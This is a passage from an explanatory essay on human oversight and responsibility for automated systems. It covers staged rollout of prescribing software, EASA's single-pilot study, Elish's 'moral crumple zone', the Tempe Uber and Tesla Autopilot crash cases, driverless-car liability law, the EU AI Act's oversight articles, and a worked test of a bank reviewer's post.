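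The organisation should also decide beforehand which results will restore closer review. If it waits, it will already have reassigned the reviewers and will have a reason to explain bad results away. A single serious injury should bring back prior approval for that kind of case until someone has found the cause. For less serious errors, a threshold based on the number of errors works better. If the acceptable error rate is 0.1%, a system with that rate would make three or more errors in 500 checks only about 1.4% of the time, so three errors are a good reason to return to the previous stage.

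A new version of the software should restart the count, at least for the parts of the task it affects. The 500 cases were evidence about the old version, and even an upgrade that is better on average can be worse for some patients. The count should also restart when the software begins to handle new drugs or new groups of people.

If reviewers catch only a third of planted errors, the organisation cannot use a clean record to justify moving to the next stage. It could give reviewers fewer cases, train them or find a better automated check. Adding more reviews by the same overloaded people would do little good.

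All of this assumes there are still enough physicians for closer review. If there were not, Nolla Health would have to issue fewer prescriptions, and the agreement with the regulator should include this requirement.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Airline crews have shrunk before as equipment improved. Some long-distance airliners once carried five people on the flight deck. Airlines removed the radio operator, then the navigator, and finally the flight engineer, leaving two pilots. On long flights, airlines carry one or two extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest.

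Manufacturers proposed going further with "extended minimum crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise, the long and usually quiet middle of the flight, while the other rested. An airline could then fly some long routes with a smaller crew. A more distant proposal was to have a single pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both proposals and published its conclusions in 2025. The study found that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as having two.

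The autopilot handles routine flying well, so the reasons mostly concerned other risks. A pilot alone might fall ill or fall asleep with nobody there to notice. The resting pilot would need time to wake up properly and understand the situation before they could help much. Two pilots also catch each other's mistakes and share the work when something goes wrong. A toilet break is also a safety problem if only one pilot is awake.

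The second pilot is there mainly for events that most crews never experience. Counting how often the second pilot changes anything during the cruise would make the job look almost unnecessary, much as a low correction rate did for the insurance reviewers.

Staged introduction is also much less informative here than in Utah. To show with 95% confidence that a new arrangement causes fewer than one fatal accident in a million flights, an airline would need about three million flights without one, exposing passengers to the risk it was trying to measure. EASA therefore had to rely on analysing what could go wrong, and it put the burden of proof on those who wanted the smaller crew. Anthropic compared its automated check with how people reviewed commands, including those who barely looked, while EASA used the far harder standard of two trained pilots, who already achieve a very low accident rate.

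EASA has set aside work on rules for flying with one pilot at the controls, though it has not permanently ruled out smaller crews. It turned to "smart cockpit" technology, which could first make two-pilot flights safer. Equipment that reliably detects an incapacitated pilot, for example, would be useful on any airliner and would also remove one of the main objections to leaving a pilot alone. For now, European airliners need two pilots at the controls.

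## Deciding who is responsible when the machine does most of the work

An airliner must have two pilots, but American rules make one of them, the pilot in command, directly responsible for the flight and give that pilot the final authority. The anthropologist Elish points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this rule has stayed the same for decades, although autopilots now do most of the flying.

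"Responsible" can mean several things, and a designer needs to keep them apart:

- **Duty** is the work a person is supposed to do, such as watching a screen or approving a payment.
- **Power** is the ability to change the outcome in time.
- **Liability** is what the person faces if somebody gets hurt, such as damages, dismissal or a criminal charge.

Automation can reduce an operator's duties and power without changing their liability. In an Airbus working normally, the flight computer overrides any command that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. This leaves the pilot with less work and less control, which usually makes flying safer, but the pilot's legal position does not change. The rules for approving autopilots widen this gap between control and liability. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over.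 If the takeover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed under these rules.

Losing the power to decide can also change how people see their part in an accident. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a crash than those with one. These are only feelings, but overseers who think their decisions make no difference may make them less carefully.

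Employers usually have to pay for harm their staff cause at work, but the workers still bear any criminal liability and damage to their reputations.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

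One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the tank, so the operators had to infer it from another, misleading reading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

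Some accidents with machines do not produce a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The public blamed the machine. Elish suggests this was because the technician could not have known about the fault, and because the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. Blame is more likely to fall on the operator when an accident makes headlines before anyone has investigated it.

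### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel as the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the job in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Vasquez had to watch the road and the system with hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

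The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds beforehand. Uber had programmed it to then wait for a second, in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to take over. After that second, it still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if braking could prevent a crash, not just make it less severe.

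Uber had also set the car to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system.

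The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. About five months earlier, the company had removed the second employee from each car so that it could run more cars, which left the driver to take notes as well. A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. In the 11 months before March 2018, Uber's occasional checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against phones. The company therefore had good reason to suspect that the problem went beyond one careless employee.

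Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash. A year later, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminally charging the company, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Wamsley that this did not exonerate Uber. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020.

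The case ended in July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) gives both sides' arguments. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence said the show was playing on one phone while Vasquez was looking at work messages on another. It also argued that Uber shared the blame, because an accident was bound to happen once the company put one person alone in the car.

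Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. A driver watching the road could probably have saved Herzberg, so Vasquez did have power over the outcome for a few seconds. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although Uber had months to restore the braking, put back the second employee or watch the videos. Research had long shown that people are poor at watching for rare failures, so Uber could have predicted that some of its drivers would stop paying attention.

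Within about two weeks of the crash, well before the NTSB had finished its work, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. This is the rush to judgement that Elish warns about. However, Elish's theory is about public perceptions of blame and does not cover how a court should divide it.

### When the maker shares the blame

A civil jury can divide blame by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

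In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation was Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total losses. The punitive damages were a separate punishment for Tesla's conduct, so the company owed far more than that share.

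McGee and Vasquez made much the same mistake, but the Florida jury could hold McGee mainly responsible and still make the manufacturer pay for its part. A criminal court can only decide whether the defendant is guilty. A designer who wants to know who will be held responsible for a failure therefore has to consider both civil and criminal cases.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was pending as of July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v Tesla Inc*. The Chamber argues that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks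 court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

### Cars with no driver to blame

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police have no driver to ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and had to let it go without a ticket. Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

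From 2028, another California law will let local authorities impose penalties of up to $10,000 if a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

Fines of this size are unlikely to trouble a large company, but a regulator that can restrict where the cars operate has much more influence. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a construction closure, and that the company then suspended freeway trips across the country. Waymo's good overall safety record did not prevent the ban. The consequences fell on the company, which was also the only party that could fix the software.

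Gil (2026), in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*, reports that Uber and its partners Nuro and Lucid have begun testing cars in the Bay Area without safety drivers. If one of these cars kills somebody, prosecutors will have to look at the companies and the people who run them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also covers cars that drive themselves for only part of a journey. For each approved type of car, a company must take responsibility for how the car drives itself. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. When the car signals, that person must take over within a set period, and is responsible for the driving again after that. The Act therefore moves liability along with control, although its main provisions still need detailed regulations before they take effect.

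When the driver is removed, blame can fall on other road users rather than the company. Elish notes that Google attributed almost all the accidents involving its early self-driving cars to human drivers, many of whom had run into the back of the car. Similarly, of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars that the NTSB counted before the one in Tempe, 25 involved another vehicle hitting the test car from behind. Perhaps the automated cars braked unexpectedly. But rear-end collisions are also common between ordinary cars, so an assessor would need to compare the rates before blaming the software.

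### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
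- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

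These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring more than a person's presence. By their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, which excludes someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgement. Oversight also does not shift liability to the overseer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, the organisation remains accountable however many decisions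 its reviewer approves. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

### Does required oversight protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules like these can do harm. He says they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. A government agency can then buy a flawed system, assign someone to check it, and claim to have dealt with the risk. If the system harms people, the agency can blame the checker. *Humanwashing* (2026), by Wilson, Swana and colleagues, quotes Green as saying that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms".

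Wilson and colleagues point to a similar problem in the GDPR. Some of its protections apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation has an incentive to say that a person was involved. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But a customer who gets a refusal letter still cannot easily tell whether the person who signed it considered the case.

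The best reply to Green is that an overseer can be useful without catching errors one by one. Suppose a benefits agency's software stops a woman's payments because it has confused her with somebody of the same name. A reviewer who checks hundreds of cases a day would probably miss the mistake, but the woman will notice it immediately. If she can appeal to a named official, she can supply the missing fact herself, and the official doesn't have to watch a screen for hours in case something goes wrong. If 50 people complain about the same mistake in a week, an official with the power to stop the software can protect everyone the mistake has not yet affected.

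This reply supports a right of appeal and a power to stop, but not routine approval. It is also limited, because people cannot appeal against a decision they never hear about, such as an employer's software discarding their application, and an appeal comes too late to protect a pedestrian in the path of a car.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. Agencies could still keep a named official, but they could not treat having one as proof that the system is safe.

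### Testing one reviewer's post

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to intervene and a way to change the result. Gaube and colleagues also list skill and willingness, and note that reviewers may face consequences for intervening. Together, these make a practical test: does the named person have the information, time, skill, authority and freedom from penalty needed to change the outcome?

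*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has an example of a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day and approves the "freezes" among them. Suppose the reviewer works for a bank whose software proposes freezing accounts that it suspects of fraud, and the reviewer's name goes on each decision. The other details here are invented. An assessor who spends a day with the reviewer might find the following:

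| What the reviewer needs | What the assessor finds | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows a risk score and a one-line reason, but not the account's history | No |
| Time | There are 96 seconds for each case, while a proper check takes ten minutes | No |
| Skill | The reviewer has investigated fraud for five years | Yes |
| Authority | The reviewer can reject a freeze without asking anyone | Yes |
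| Freedom from penalty | Managers record every fraud the reviewer lets through, but not the honest customers whose accounts the reviewer freezes | No |

The bank could truthfully tell a regulator that an experienced investigator with full authority approves every freeze. But the investigator cannot tell which freezes are wrong, and takes a personal risk by rejecting one. Experience and authority don't make up for this, because a person who lacks any one of experience, authority, the means to spot errors, or the freedom to reject them may be unable to change the outcome. A high approval rate would not show whether the investigator could change it.

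The assessor should watch the work over a whole shift, because a post that looks workable on paper can still fail in practice. Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a few seconds to react, the training to drive the car and full authority to brake. But Uber could not count on a person alone in the car to keep watching the road, trip after trip. Planting errors late in a shift would show whether the bank's reviewer also stops paying attention.

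If the answer is no, the bank can provide what the reviewer lacks. It could show the reviewer each account's history, record wrongly frozen accounts as carefully as missed frauds, and send only the 48 least certain cases a day, which at ten minutes each fill an eight-hour shift. Uber made similar changes after the crash. It put a second employee back in each car, installed a camera system that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

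Otherwise, the bank should move responsibility from the reviewer to a senior manager, who would answer for the software's error rate and have the power to switch it off. The bank would take the reviewer's name off the freezes and tell customers that software made the decision, which would make it harder to deny them the GDPR's protections for automated decisions. The reviewer could then handle appeals, with ten minutes for each and the customer on the telephone to explain what the payments were for.

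The bank should apply the same test to the manager's role. If the manager never sees the complaints, the bank has to share them. If only the board can switch the software off, the board should be responsible for the freezes.
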